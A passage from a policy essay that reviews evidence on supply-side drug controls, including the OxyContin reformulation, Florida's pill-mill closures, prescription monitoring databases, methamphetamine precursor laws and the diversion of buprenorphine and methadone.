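Another change in the high-misuse states at the same time could also explain the rise in heroin deaths, but the researchers tested the most likely ones. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise once they accounted for OxyContin. Heroin prices did not fall more in the high-misuse states, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. Leaving out Florida, which was closing its clinics at the time, made little difference to the results.

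The researchers found no reduction in total overdose deaths. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs seem to have fallen, but heroin deaths rose and fentanyl deaths may have too. The estimates for total deaths are imprecise, so a modest net change in either direction remains possible. Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the states for longer and found that states with more OxyContin misuse before the redesign had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. They concluded that the redesign had helped illegal drug markets grow and that total overdose deaths had risen as a result.

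The main challenge to this research comes from studies, cited in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, that found the switch from pills to heroin began before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but an earlier trend doesn't explain why deaths suddenly accelerated after the redesign, or why they accelerated most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. People were also misusing other strong pills, including Opana ER, a close substitute for OxyContin, so a study of OxyContin alone may be incomplete.

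The best defense of the redesign is that it may stop people from starting. In AEA's *The heroin balloon* (2018), an article from the American Economic Association, Alpert says that the redesign may have pushed existing users to heroin in the short run but could reduce new misuse later. A three-year study would mostly miss this benefit. The balance can be written as

change in yearly deaths = d × [E × (s × r − 1) − P],

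where E is the number of existing users who give up the restricted drug, s is the share of them who switch to another drug, r is how many times deadlier that drug is, P is the number of people who never start because of the control, and d is the yearly risk of death from the restricted drug.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a control leads 1,000 people to give up a drug, and that 30% of them switch to one that is five times as deadly. The control then adds as many deaths as 500 more users of the original drug would. If it also stops 100 people a year from starting, yearly deaths return to their old level after five years, and it takes about another five to make up for the extra deaths in between. This assumes that nobody who switches recovers or dies, and that everyone who never starts would otherwise have kept using the drug. The example shows how a control can increase deaths for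 years and still save lives in the end, and why the result depends heavily on how deadly the substitute is.

Making pills hard to crush also doesn't help people who never crushed them. When Canada debated requiring crush-resistant pills, opponents could point out that most Canadian opioid deaths had not involved crushing, snorting or injecting pills, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*.

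### Florida's pill mills

In the 2000s, lax rules let "pill mills" spread across Florida. These pain clinics prescribed and sold opioids to almost anyone who could pay, including residents of other states. According to *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder*, clinics in South Florida distributed a disproportionately large share of the country's oxycodone. Laws that Florida passed in 2010 and 2011 shut down many of the pill mills.

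*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) compares deaths in Florida before and after the closures. Overdose deaths rose by 61% between 2003 and 2009, then fell from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012. Over the same two years, the rate of deaths from prescription drugs fell by 23.2%, from 14.5 to 11.1 per 100,000. Oxycodone deaths fell by about half and doctors prescribed less of the drug, as one would expect if the closures had reduced supply.

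The same figures give a rough idea of how many people switched drugs in those two years. Deaths from all overdoses fell from 17.0 to 14.0 per 100,000, slightly less than the fall in prescription-drug deaths, so deaths that involved no prescription drug must have risen, from about 2.5 to 2.9. That increase offset only about an eighth of the fall in prescription-drug deaths, so in the short run Florida did much better than the OxyContin results would suggest.

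However, Johnson and colleagues had no comparison states. Purdue replaced OxyContin in the same year that Florida began its crackdown, and a simple count of deaths can't separate the effects of the two. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* also reports that opioid distribution began to decline at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, so some of Florida's decline would probably have happened without the new laws. But the clinics had also supplied people in other states, and closing them could have reduced supply there too. Those states therefore may not show what would have happened without the closures.

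After Florida's initial improvement, opioid deaths rose as people turned to heroin and counterfeit pills, according to *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation*. By 2021, fentanyl was involved in 50 times as many deaths in the state as in 2010. In 2022, Florida recorded 7,827 overdose deaths, almost three times the 2012 figure. Closing pill mills can't explain the whole increase, because fentanyl also reached states that had few of them.

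*Opioids and Chronic Pain* faults the states for acting late. By 2012 many people were already misusing opioids or addicted to them, and when the clinics closed, they could no longer get or afford the pills. If Florida had closed the clinics ten years earlier, it would have cut off fewer dependent people and prevented more people from becoming dependent.

### Databases that doctors must check

A patient can collect opioids from several doctors who don't know about each other, a practice called doctor shopping. To prevent it, nearly every state has set up a prescription database, called a prescription drug monitoring program. A doctor who looks up a patient there can see whether someone else has just prescribed the same drug.

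Few doctors used state prescription drug monitoring programs when checking them was optional. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, report that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians had created a login in the first year of the state's voluntary system. In Rhode Island, officials estimated that doctors used the state's system for only 10% of prescriptions. When New York made checking compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

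Buchmueller and Carey used this difference to test whether a database works when doctors use it. Between 2007 and 2013, 17 states introduced a database without requiring anyone to check it, while 10 states adopted a requirement to check one. They took prescription records from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, and compared how opioid use changed in states with and without a new law.

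Voluntary databases had no detectable effect. Compulsory ones reduced the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by more than 15%. The share who made at least four visits to new doctors within six months also fell by 15%. Some laws required checks only for certain clinics or drugs, or only when a doctor was already suspicious of the patient. The broadest laws, which required a check whether or not the doctor was suspicious, reduced excessive quantities of opioids the most. Use of statins and antidepressants, which people rarely misuse, did not change, so the effect probably did not come from a general change in medical care.

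Some patients got around the databases by crossing state lines, because states hardly shared their records. After a state required doctors to check its database, its residents were noticeably more likely to get opioids from doctors in other states. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues) found the same kind of evasion among long-term users. It also found that doctors responded by prescribing opioids to fewer patients, without changing the doses of the rest. A long-term user might therefore lose their whole supply at once.

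The evidence that databases prevent overdoses is weaker. Buchmueller and Carey found fewer opioid poisonings in states with compulsory checks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some studies link databases to more heroin deaths, while others find no link. In Florida, opioid deaths fell 25% between 2010 and 2012. The clinic closures and the new OxyContin are more likely causes than the state's database, which sometimes gets the credit, because so few doctors had signed up for it in its first year.

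Doctor shopping also accounts for only part of the diversion. *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”* estimates that at most about 0.7% of opioid patients in 2008 were doctor shoppers, although each of them may obtain many pills. In the survey by Harris and colleagues, most illicitly obtained drugs came from friends and family. A database records who collected a prescription but not who took the pills. *Diversion Alert* (Martin and Desrosiers, 2016) cites a study of people charged with trafficking prescription drugs in Maine in 2014, in which 76% had no matching record in the state's database.

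### The 2014 rule on hydrocodone

Hydrocodone, usually combined with a milder painkiller, was the most commonly prescribed opioid in the United States when the Drug Enforcement Administration tightened the rules on it. From October 6, 2014, doctors could prescribe these combinations in fewer circumstances, and patients needed a new prescription for every refill. National prescriptions fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015.

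*Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) examined whether demand had moved to 31 online drug markets. These are anonymous websites where independent sellers advertise drugs and buyers pay in cryptocurrency and leave reviews. The researchers used software to copy the sites about every two weeks from late 2013 to July 2016. The researchers could not observe sales, so they counted reviews instead.

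They then fitted a straight line to prescription opioids' share of all drug sales by American sellers and allowed its slope to change on the day the rule took effect. By July 2016 the share had reached 13.7%, compared with an estimated 6.7% had the earlier trend continued. They found no similar increase for sedatives, stimulants or steroids, or for prescription opioids from sellers in other countries. Sales rose before the number of listings did, which suggests that sellers were responding to demand.

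Buyers also moved to stronger drugs. Fentanyl sold the least of the four main prescription opioids on these sites just before the rule, but by July 2016 it was the second best seller. Martin and colleagues connect this to the "iron law of prohibition", the idea that restrictions push illegal markets toward more potent products. They suggest that some customers may have come for hydrocodone and then discovered oxycodone and fentanyl.

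The study can't show that people who lost their prescriptions were the ones buying online, and it can't rule out other causes. Customers of these markets tend to be men under 25, who are not typical pain patients, and hydrocodone's share of prescription opioid sales hardly changed. Fentanyl also complicates the data because both drug companies and illegal laboratories make it, so some sales counted as prescription opioids may have had nothing to do with prescriptions.

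Using shares is also a problem. Relative to earlier trends, prescription opioids gained about 3.9 percentage points a year after the rule, while illicit opioids such as heroin lost about 4.2, so opioids as a whole gained no share relative to trend. Perhaps many of the additional buyers would otherwise have bought heroin on the same sites. That would still be a change in what people bought, but much weaker evidence that the rule had driven patients into the illegal market.

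### Closing the online markets

Police have repeatedly closed such sites. Silk Road, the first large one, opened in 2011, and the FBI shut it down in October 2013. A second Silk Road opened about five weeks later, and many other markets appeared. In November 2014, police in several countries closed the second Silk Road and a number of its rivals in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) found that the operation's effects were limited in time and scope. Many dealers quit, but prices did not rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers could easily meet demand.

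*Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* describes the darknet drug trade as a market that reorganizes after each site closure. It cites the Global Drug Survey, in which the share of respondents who got at least some of their drugs from darknet sites rose from 4.7% in 2014 to 15% in 2020. The survey's respondents are not typical of all drug users, but the increase is hard to reconcile with closures deterring buyers.

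In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, one of the largest markets, and ran it for about a month, collecting information on buyers and sellers. Meanwhile the FBI closed AlphaBay, the biggest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, which the police were still running. In July the authorities announced what they had done.

The police takeover of Hansa could do more damage than an ordinary closure because of how these markets create trust. Buyers and sellers usually don't know each other. According to *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users*, they rely on public reviews and on the site's operators, who settle disputes over undelivered orders. When police close a site, a seller with a good reputation can move to another one under the same name. After Hansa, sellers had to worry that the police knew that name, and buyers had to consider that the police might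 be running the next site too.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for the displaced sellers on Dream Market, another large site. Many from AlphaBay turned up there, but those from Hansa were more likely to stay away or to return under an identity the researchers could not recognize. Sellers who change their identity lose their reviews. This is the best evidence that the Hansa operation did more than a simple closure would have. However, the study covers only sellers over a short period, and use of online markets kept growing afterward among respondents to the Global Drug Survey. The operation may have hurt Hansa's sellers badly without greatly changing how many people bought drugs.

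Such markets also account for only a minority of drug sales. A recent estimate put sales on the sites serving Europe at about €750,000 a day. Even if police had closed them permanently, most buyers could have gone to a local dealer.

### Why some users moved to something worse

The 2014 hydrocodone rule seems to have affected people differently depending on whether they still had a doctor to prescribe something else. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found that among older patients with early-stage breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%. Use of tramadol, a weaker opioid, increased the most. These patients could switch to another legal drug of known strength, while customers of the online markets were increasingly buying fentanyl. But the rule may not explain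 all of the shift. Among lung cancer patients near the end of life, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found a steady decline in opioid use and no sudden change when the rule took effect.

People who already depended on a drug were the most likely to move to something worse. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs after the redesign. Of those, 70% chose heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. An occasional user may give up when pills become harder to get, but someone who is addicted will go through withdrawal and has a strong reason to find a replacement the same day.

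This makes databases hard to judge, because the effect on a patient depends on what the doctor does after finding a problem. Refusing to prescribe appears to reduce diversion but may send the patient to a dealer. The doctor could instead offer treatment, which is the response encouraged by Maine's Diversion Alert program, which tells doctors and pharmacists when people have been charged with drug offenses. Martin and Desrosiers found that after a year, Maine's prescribers were communicating more with the other people treating a patient and were less likely to discharge patients who had been arrested. The evidence is weak, because only 202 people in Maine completed the second survey, compared with 862 for the first, and the survey did not measure overdoses.

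Broader controls may not solve the problem either. Alpert and colleagues argue that the OxyContin redesign failed partly because it covered only one drug, and that policies targeting opioids and their substitutes together could work better. Such policies would stop people from switching between brands of pills, but if every prescription opioid becomes harder to get while heroin and fentanyl remain easy to buy, a dependent person has fewer safe alternatives than before.

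Alpert recommends treating the addiction itself, partly with medication. The usual medications, buprenorphine and methadone, are also opioids, and they give a dependent person a legal substitute much safer than heroin.

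## Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine

The controls on opioids worked through manufacturers, doctors and pharmacies, because most of the pills began as legal products. Illegal producers make almost all the methamphetamine that Americans misuse, so since the late 1980s the US government has tried to restrict the chemicals they use to make it. These are mainly ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also active ingredients in common cold medicines.

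### Why regulators went after the ingredients

Controls on an ingredient had already helped end the illegal trade in Quaaludes, a sedative. In the early 1980s traffickers were sending counterfeit Quaalude pills from Colombia to the United States by the ton, but Colombia didn't produce the powder in them. Gene Haislip, who ran the Office of Diversion Control at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), told Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic* that he traced the powder to Hungary and persuaded officials there to stop exporting it. He then did the same with other suppliers, including some in Germany, Austria and China. By his account, a trade worth $2 billion or more ended.

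Methamphetamine seemed to suit the same approach, because its makers depended on a few chemicals that came from very few places. Cunningham and Finlay (2012), in *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, report that nine factories made most of the world's ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2004. Producing these two chemicals takes a complex industrial process, while the drug's other ingredients are widely available and easy to replace, according to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*

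A 1988 law made bulk sellers of the two chemicals keep records of their customers and report imports and exports. Haislip says that deaths and injuries from methamphetamine soon fell, and that ephedrine sold on the street for almost as much per kilo as cocaine. But cold medicine makers had lobbied against the bill, and he had agreed to leave tablets out of it, which he later said was a mistake.

Producers first replaced the lost powder with smuggled supplies from Mexico, which had received 70 metric tons through foreign brokers. Then they turned to the exempt tablets. In August 1995 the government extended the rules to tablets in which ephedrine was the only active medicine, and producers moved to pseudoephedrine. Pseudoephedrine had been the source material in 2% of the laboratories seized in 1994, but by 1996 it was the main source material in almost half.

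### The supply shock of 1995

Even so, producers could not adapt immediately. In 1995 federal authorities acted against some of the largest American suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the DEA seized more than 25 metric tons of the chemicals from three companies between May and December. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared California's methamphetamine market and its effects on health and crime before and after the disruption.

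| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |

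Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. A general change in drug policing probably did not cause the shock, because Cunningham and Finlay found no similar jump in heroin or cocaine prices.

It is harder to tell which action caused the shortage. Cunningham and Finlay attribute it to the new rule on ephedrine tablets. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* points to the roughly 200 tons of ephedrine that authorities blocked abroad in the 18 months to 1995, far more than the DEA seized from the three companies. All these measures targeted the supply of ingredients, so the episode is good evidence for that approach but weaker evidence that closing particular companies was enough.

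Nationally, the price took about six months to return to normal. Cunningham and Finlay suggest that it recovered faster in California because the state's producers were more sophisticated and better at adapting. They also found a much smaller effect on use across the country, estimating that the 1995 disruption and a later one reduced it by 4.1%, measured by the number of white users who sought treatment on their own. The California figures may therefore overstate the effects elsewhere.

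A temporary shortage can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose hospital admissions halved at once and then rose in a straight line to their old level over 18 months. The number prevented would be

½ × 50% × 18 months = 4.5 months of ordinary admissions.

A permanent reduction of 5% would take seven and a half years to prevent as many. Cunningham and Finlay also found that each 1% fall in methamphetamine use reduced the number of white children entering foster care by about 1.5%, so some users' families benefited too.

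The later disruption began when rules on pseudoephedrine took effect at the end of 1997. The price rose less than in 1995 but stayed high for about 12 months. Haislip had proposed such rules earlier, but after the industry complained, Congress gave everyone a year to prepare. He believes traffickers used the year to find other supplies. This may explain why the price rose less and why it did not rise until April 1998, although the rules may also have been weaker than the 1995 measures.

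Dobkin and Nicosia, whom Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the size of the 1995 effect to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubt that governments could repeat the success with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered. Despite this concentration, the effect did not last. As long as demand remained, anyone who could find another source had a strong reason to use it, and Pollack concludes in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that suppliers have too many ways to adjust.

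### Limits on pharmacy sales

By the early 2000s, many small producers were getting their ingredients from cold medicines sold in shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted these sales, and a federal law then covered the whole country. Most states let a customer buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops had to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and in most states they also had to ask for identification and record each buyer in a logbook.

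The laws began at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. In its simplest form, their equation was

labs discovered = β × law in force + state's usual level + national level that month + error.

Here β is the effect of the law. The term for the national level matters because the number of labs had started to fall before most of the laws began, so anyone comparing only 2004 with 2007 would have attributed the whole decline to the laws. In a version that also allowed for each state's own trend, the laws reduced lab discoveries by about 5 a month from an average of 13.9, or 36%. Some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, which may have helped them find labs. If so, the true number of labs fell by more than 36%.

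Methamphetamine use did not fall when the number of labs did. Dobkin and colleagues looked at workplace drug tests, which mostly reflect employed users, and at hospital tests, which are more likely to pick up heavy users. Neither showed a significant change, and the workplace results were precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about a tenth. The price, which had averaged $49 a gram, hardly changed, and purity may have risen slightly. Unlike the OxyContin redesign, the limits did not seem to push users toward other drugs, presumably because methamphetamine was still easy to buy.

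Large retail chains, including Walmart and CVS, planned to adopt similar limits nationwide in the summer of 2005. States that passed laws later may therefore already have had restrictions, which would hide some of the laws' effect. But when the researchers looked only at the 22 states that had acted before August 2005, they still found far fewer labs and no significant change in purity or drug arrests.

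The labs that closed produced too little to affect the national supply much. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws removed 26% of domestic production capacity. According to DEA estimates, about 53% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States in 2004 probably came across the southwestern border. If domestic labs supplied the remaining 47%, the laws would have cut the total supply by about 12% (26% of 47%) before anyone replaced the lost production. Imports probably replaced much of it. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the southwestern border rose by 19% and the number of labs seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

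The results differed from those in 1995 mostly because the controls affected different producers. The earlier measures hit the large producers that supplied most users, while the pharmacy limits hit people who made small amounts. An earlier study of California in the 1990s likewise found that rules aimed at small producers did not reduce hospital admissions.

Closing home labs still had benefits, because the labs leave toxic waste and can burn or kill people. *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) cites national estimates for 2005 of $29 million in cleanup and environmental costs and $32 million for injuries and deaths. Together these are about 0.3% of the $23 billion that methamphetamine cost the country that year. D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, also links the sales limits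 to less crime. A drop in crime would be a substantial additional benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the lack of any change in drug use, unless the labs themselves were causing crime.

### Prescription-only laws and purchase tracking

Two states went further and required a prescription for medicines containing pseudoephedrine. Mississippi's law, which took effect in July 2010, is easier to study because most other controls were already in place. Cunningham and colleagues compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average made up almost entirely of Tennessee, Washington, D.C., Missouri and Kentucky. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Mississippi before the law, including in the number of small labs police seized.

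Over the next two years, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic state. The researchers then repeated the comparison for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none showed as large an effect. Mississippi's decline is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but police may also have searched less hard for labs after the law passed.

The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi. Users keep buying the drug even when it gets much more expensive, so a shortage should have raised the price. The study had no usable data on drug use in the state, and its method could not detect an effect on people who made the drug only for themselves.

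Oregon's law came first but provides less evidence. It took effect within four months of the federal limits, when few labs were left to close, so researchers can't separate the law's effect from that of the limits. *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi*, a document from Oregon's legislature, reports that methamphetamine deaths in the state rose from 2007 and reached their highest level in 2014. The drug could have come from elsewhere, so these deaths don't show that the law failed to reduce home production.

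Because of these laws, people with colds spend more time getting medicine and more money on doctors. A 1992 study cited by HuffPost (2012) found that wider over-the-counter sales of cold and allergy remedies had saved Americans 1.6 million doctor visits a year. If a control closes labs without making the drug scarcer, these burdens are justified only if the labs themselves do enough harm.

Electronic purchase tracking burdens patients less. Like the prescription databases for opioids, it can reveal purchases from several shops, which a paper logbook can't. But it is less useful against groups whose members each buy a legal amount and then pool their purchases. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*, which describes a report by the US Government Accountability Office, partly attributes the renewed rise in lab incidents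 after the steep mid-2000s decline to such groups. There is little evidence on how many labs tracking prevents by itself. Sellers still have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, according to DEA's May 2025 notice, *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture*.

### The move to foreign producers

Controls in one country repeatedly moved the trade in ingredients to another. The DEA told Congress in 2003 that Canada became a source of supply after the agency broke up much of the illegal pseudoephedrine trade inside the United States. Canada then tightened its own rules. Within the United States, wholesalers remained a good target for enforcement. In Washington State, action against five suppliers of "grey market" pseudoephedrine cut reported sales of the tablets by 95%, according to DEA (2005). That figure covers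 only the sales that companies reported and does not measure how much methamphetamine people could buy.

Large producers in Mexico could replace what American labs no longer made. By 2010, Mexican imports accounted for roughly 80% of American consumption, according to a government assessment that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The Mexican producers also needed ingredients, and some bought them in large quantities. A DEA history (2026) records the seizure of $207 million in 2007 from a chemical broker who supplied these producers.

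Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, and home production in the United States then picked up again, so the trade could return to the country as well as leave it. Large Mexican producers later switched to other ingredients, which made controls on cold medicines largely irrelevant to them and a shortage like that of 1995 much harder to repeat. Controls on an AI capability similarly weaken when the capability gets cheaper to reproduce.

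Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s, before most of these controls began. They think its falling price may have drawn users away from cocaine. In Pennsylvania, methamphetamine seizures rose 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, according to DEA data cited in *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. Seizures depend partly on police effort, but low prices and high potency are hard to explain unless supply is plentiful.

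Cunningham and colleagues think international controls might succeed where state laws failed if they left no unregulated source. The campaign against Quaaludes came close to meeting that condition because Haislip could visit the few countries that exported the powder. For methamphetamine, governments would now have to control several sets of ingredients in many countries, including chemicals with far more legitimate buyers than ephedrine had.

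## Buprenorphine and methadone: diversion where treatment is scarce

Governments restrict pseudoephedrine because people can make methamphetamine from it. They also restrict methadone and buprenorphine, the main medicines for opioid addiction, because both are opioids and some patients sell them. A diverted dose can kill the buyer, but it can also replace heroin or fentanyl, so less diversion doesn't always mean less harm.

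Both medicines prevent withdrawal and reduce cravings. Methadone activates the brain's opioid receptors fully and buprenorphine only partly. Beyond a certain dose, taking more buprenorphine has no further effect, which makes a fatal overdose less likely, as McKenna explains in *Impact of Decriminalizing Buprenorphine Diversion* (2026). Some buprenorphine tablets, including Suboxone, also contain naloxone, which can bring on withdrawal if someone injects them. Americans can get methadone for addiction only through certified clinics, but can get buprenorphine from an ordinary pharmacy.

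### What the buyers want

*Understanding the use of diverted buprenorphine* (Cicero, Ellis and Chilcoat, 2018) reports on a survey of 303 American adults whose main drug was an opioid; 175 of them (58%) had used diverted buprenorphine. *Non-prescribed use of methadone and buprenorphine prior to opioid substitution treatment* (Johnson and Richert, 2019) reports on interviews in 2012 with 411 patients at 11 Swedish clinics. About 88% had at some point taken methadone without a prescription, and 81% had taken buprenorphine without one. Respondents in both studies could give more than one reason for their use.

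| Reason for use | US, buprenorphine | Sweden, buprenorphine | Sweden, buprenorphine with naloxone | Sweden, methadone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid withdrawal | 79% | 84.5% | 77.4% | 89.5% |
| Stay off heroin or other drugs | 67% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 52.4% |
| Wean themselves off drugs | 53% | 51.8% | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Get high | 52% | 31.2% | 17.8% | 29.4% |

Most buyers were treating a symptom but not necessarily trying to quit. Someone may take buprenorphine to get through a day without heroin, and 44% of the Swedish users cited a lack of heroin as a reason. About half of the American users had taken it to get high or alter their mood, though only 4% called it their drug of choice.

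Both studies may overstate therapeutic use. Chilcoat worked for Indivior, which makes buprenorphine products, and Johnson and Richert interviewed only people who had entered treatment. *How Motivations for Using Buprenorphine Products Differ From Using Opioid Analgesics* examined online discussions among recreational users and found that they mentioned getting high relatively often. That sample is biased toward recreational use, but the study's warning that poor access alone may not explain illicit use seems right.

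Poor access explains some of the diversion. *Scope of, Motivations for, and Outcomes Associated with Buprenorphine Diversion*, a review of 57 American studies by Rubel, Eisenstat and colleagues, cites Lofwall and Havens (2012), who found that trying and failing to get buprenorphine treatment led people to use the diverted drug. In the survey by Cicero and colleagues, a third of the people who had used diverted buprenorphine had struggled to find a doctor or obtain the drug. Of that third, 81% would have preferred a prescription. Like the testers and biologists who couldn't get Claude Mythos, they had a legitimate use for the product but no easy legal way to get it.

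Many other buyers had already been in treatment. *Characterization of diverted buprenorphine use among adults entering corrections-based drug treatment* covers 12,007 people in Kentucky, over a quarter of whom had used diverted buprenorphine in the year before incarceration. Of those who had, 77% had previously received some kind of treatment for drug problems. Their difficulty may have been staying in treatment rather than finding it.

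### How much patients pass on

Estimates of how many patients divert their medicine vary widely. In the American studies that Rubel and colleagues reviewed, at most 4.8% of patients in treatment did so. But in an earlier Swedish study by Johnson and Richert, 68% of patients said they had sold or shared their medicine at some point, and 24% said they had done so in the past month.

The American figures are probably too low. They come from a few small or medium-sized studies, some of which relied on drug tests. A patient who sells half their tablets can still test positive for the drug. The Swedish researchers asked patients in confidence. In their 2012 interviews, 70% of people who had used buprenorphine illicitly had bought or received some from a patient in treatment, which would be hard to explain if almost no patients diverted it.

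This complicates the case for expanding treatment to reduce diversion. Rubel and colleagues argue that expansion should work because patients rarely divert and people in treatment have less reason to buy. If patients are also the main suppliers, each new patient removes a buyer but may add a seller. The street price should then fall, but the number of tablets sold could rise or fall.

### The Czech Republic

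The Czech Republic, where treatment was scarce and expensive, had one of Europe's largest problems with diverted buprenorphine. In *The complex relation between access to opioid agonist therapy and diversion*, Mravčík, Janíková and colleagues (2018) report that the country had an estimated 12,500 long-term opioid users in 2016. Of these, 7,300 mainly used buprenorphine, mostly by injection, and 3,400 mainly used heroin. Only about 4,000 people were in treatment.

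Most buprenorphine patients paid the full price themselves. At 8 milligrams a day, a month's treatment cost about $80 for Suboxone and $250 for buprenorphine without naloxone, when the minimum wage was about $420 a month. Insurance covered Suboxone only under strict conditions, and the largest insurer paid for just 157 patients in 2014.

Patients therefore sold tablets to pay for their treatment. The street price was usually double the pharmacy price, so someone who needed 30 tablets a month could buy 60 and cover the full cost by selling half. Patients got the extra tablets by visiting several doctors, which was easy because any doctor could prescribe buprenorphine and the authorities didn't punish doctors who failed to report patients to the national register. In *Challenges in implementing opioid agonist therapy in Lebanon*, patients there also describe selling tablets to pay for their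 treatment.

The Czech estimates of buprenorphine supply and use are hard to reconcile. Pharmacies and clinics received 3 to 4 kilograms a year, enough for only about 1,200 people at 8 milligrams a day. That is far less than some 3,300 patients and 7,300 illicit users would need. Many of these people may take very small doses or use the drug for only part of the year, tablets may come from abroad, or the estimates of users may be too high.

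Restrictions also seem to have helped the illicit market grow. In 2003 the government began requiring special forms for buprenorphine prescriptions, which temporarily made the drug harder to get from doctors. The manufacturer's supply ran short in the same period, and street demand rose. When buprenorphine was temporarily unavailable in Prague in 2012, the street price rose to as much as six times the pharmacy price.

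But tight control can stop diversion, as it did with methadone in the Czech Republic. Methadone was free to patients, only 12 specialized centers and some prisons provided it, and pharmacies didn't stock it as a finished product. Almost none reached the street, but only about 700 patients received it.

Other countries provide better evidence against the claim that wider access always reduces diversion. In France, any general practitioner can prescribe buprenorphine, and researchers cited by Johnson and Richert attribute 15–20% of prescriptions to doctor shopping. Some of the tablets went to Sweden, where treatment was harder to get. Swedish authorities traced buprenorphine seized by police and found that over 90% of the tablets with a known origin came from abroad, mainly France. The foreign share of the whole market may be lower, because police probably put less effort into catching patients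 who share with friends.

Sweden then expanded treatment from under 600 patients before 2000 to almost 4,000 in 2013. Autopsies found methadone or buprenorphine in 9 people in 1998 and 201 in 2013. In a study of such deaths, only a fifth of the dead had a prescription. Other drugs also turned up more often in autopsies, so the expansion doesn't explain the whole increase, but more treatment didn't end diversion. Lowering the price for existing Czech patients might work better, because it would remove their main reason to sell without adding new suppliers.

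The effect of diversion on deaths varied by country. Czech opioid overdose deaths fell from 56 in 2001 to between 10 and 20 in most later years, as buprenorphine replaced much of the heroin, and toxicologists found buprenorphine in only two of the dead. Users had moved to a safer drug, the opposite of what followed the OxyContin redesign. In Finland, a similar switch between 2000 and 2004 brought fewer heroin deaths but a sharp rise in deaths linked to buprenorphine. Mravčík and colleagues can't explain the difference, and they caution that their account of the Czech case doesn't prove causation.

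### Watching patients take methadone

Methadone is more dangerous than buprenorphine, so preventing its diversion could do more good. In the 1990s, British pharmacists began watching patients swallow their daily dose. The practice became widespread in Scotland between 1995 and 2000, and in England between 1999 and 2005.

Strang, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of supervision of methadone consumption on deaths related to methadone overdose*, used the difference in timing to study its effect. Doctors were prescribing far more methadone each year, so a simple count of deaths would have been misleading. The researchers instead calculated

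deaths per million doses = methadone deaths ÷ millions of 60-milligram doses prescribed.

These are the results for deaths in which methadone was the only drug involved:

| | 1993–1996 | 1997–2000 | 2005–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 19.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| England | 27.1 | 24.8 | 5.8 |

The rate fell first in Scotland and later in England, as one would expect if supervision had caused the decline. Strang and colleagues found no sign of a heroin shortage or a drop in heroin users that could explain the decline, and average methadone doses had risen only slowly. Deaths involving methadone and other drugs also fell, from 58 to 14 per million doses in Scotland and from 46 to 12 in England.

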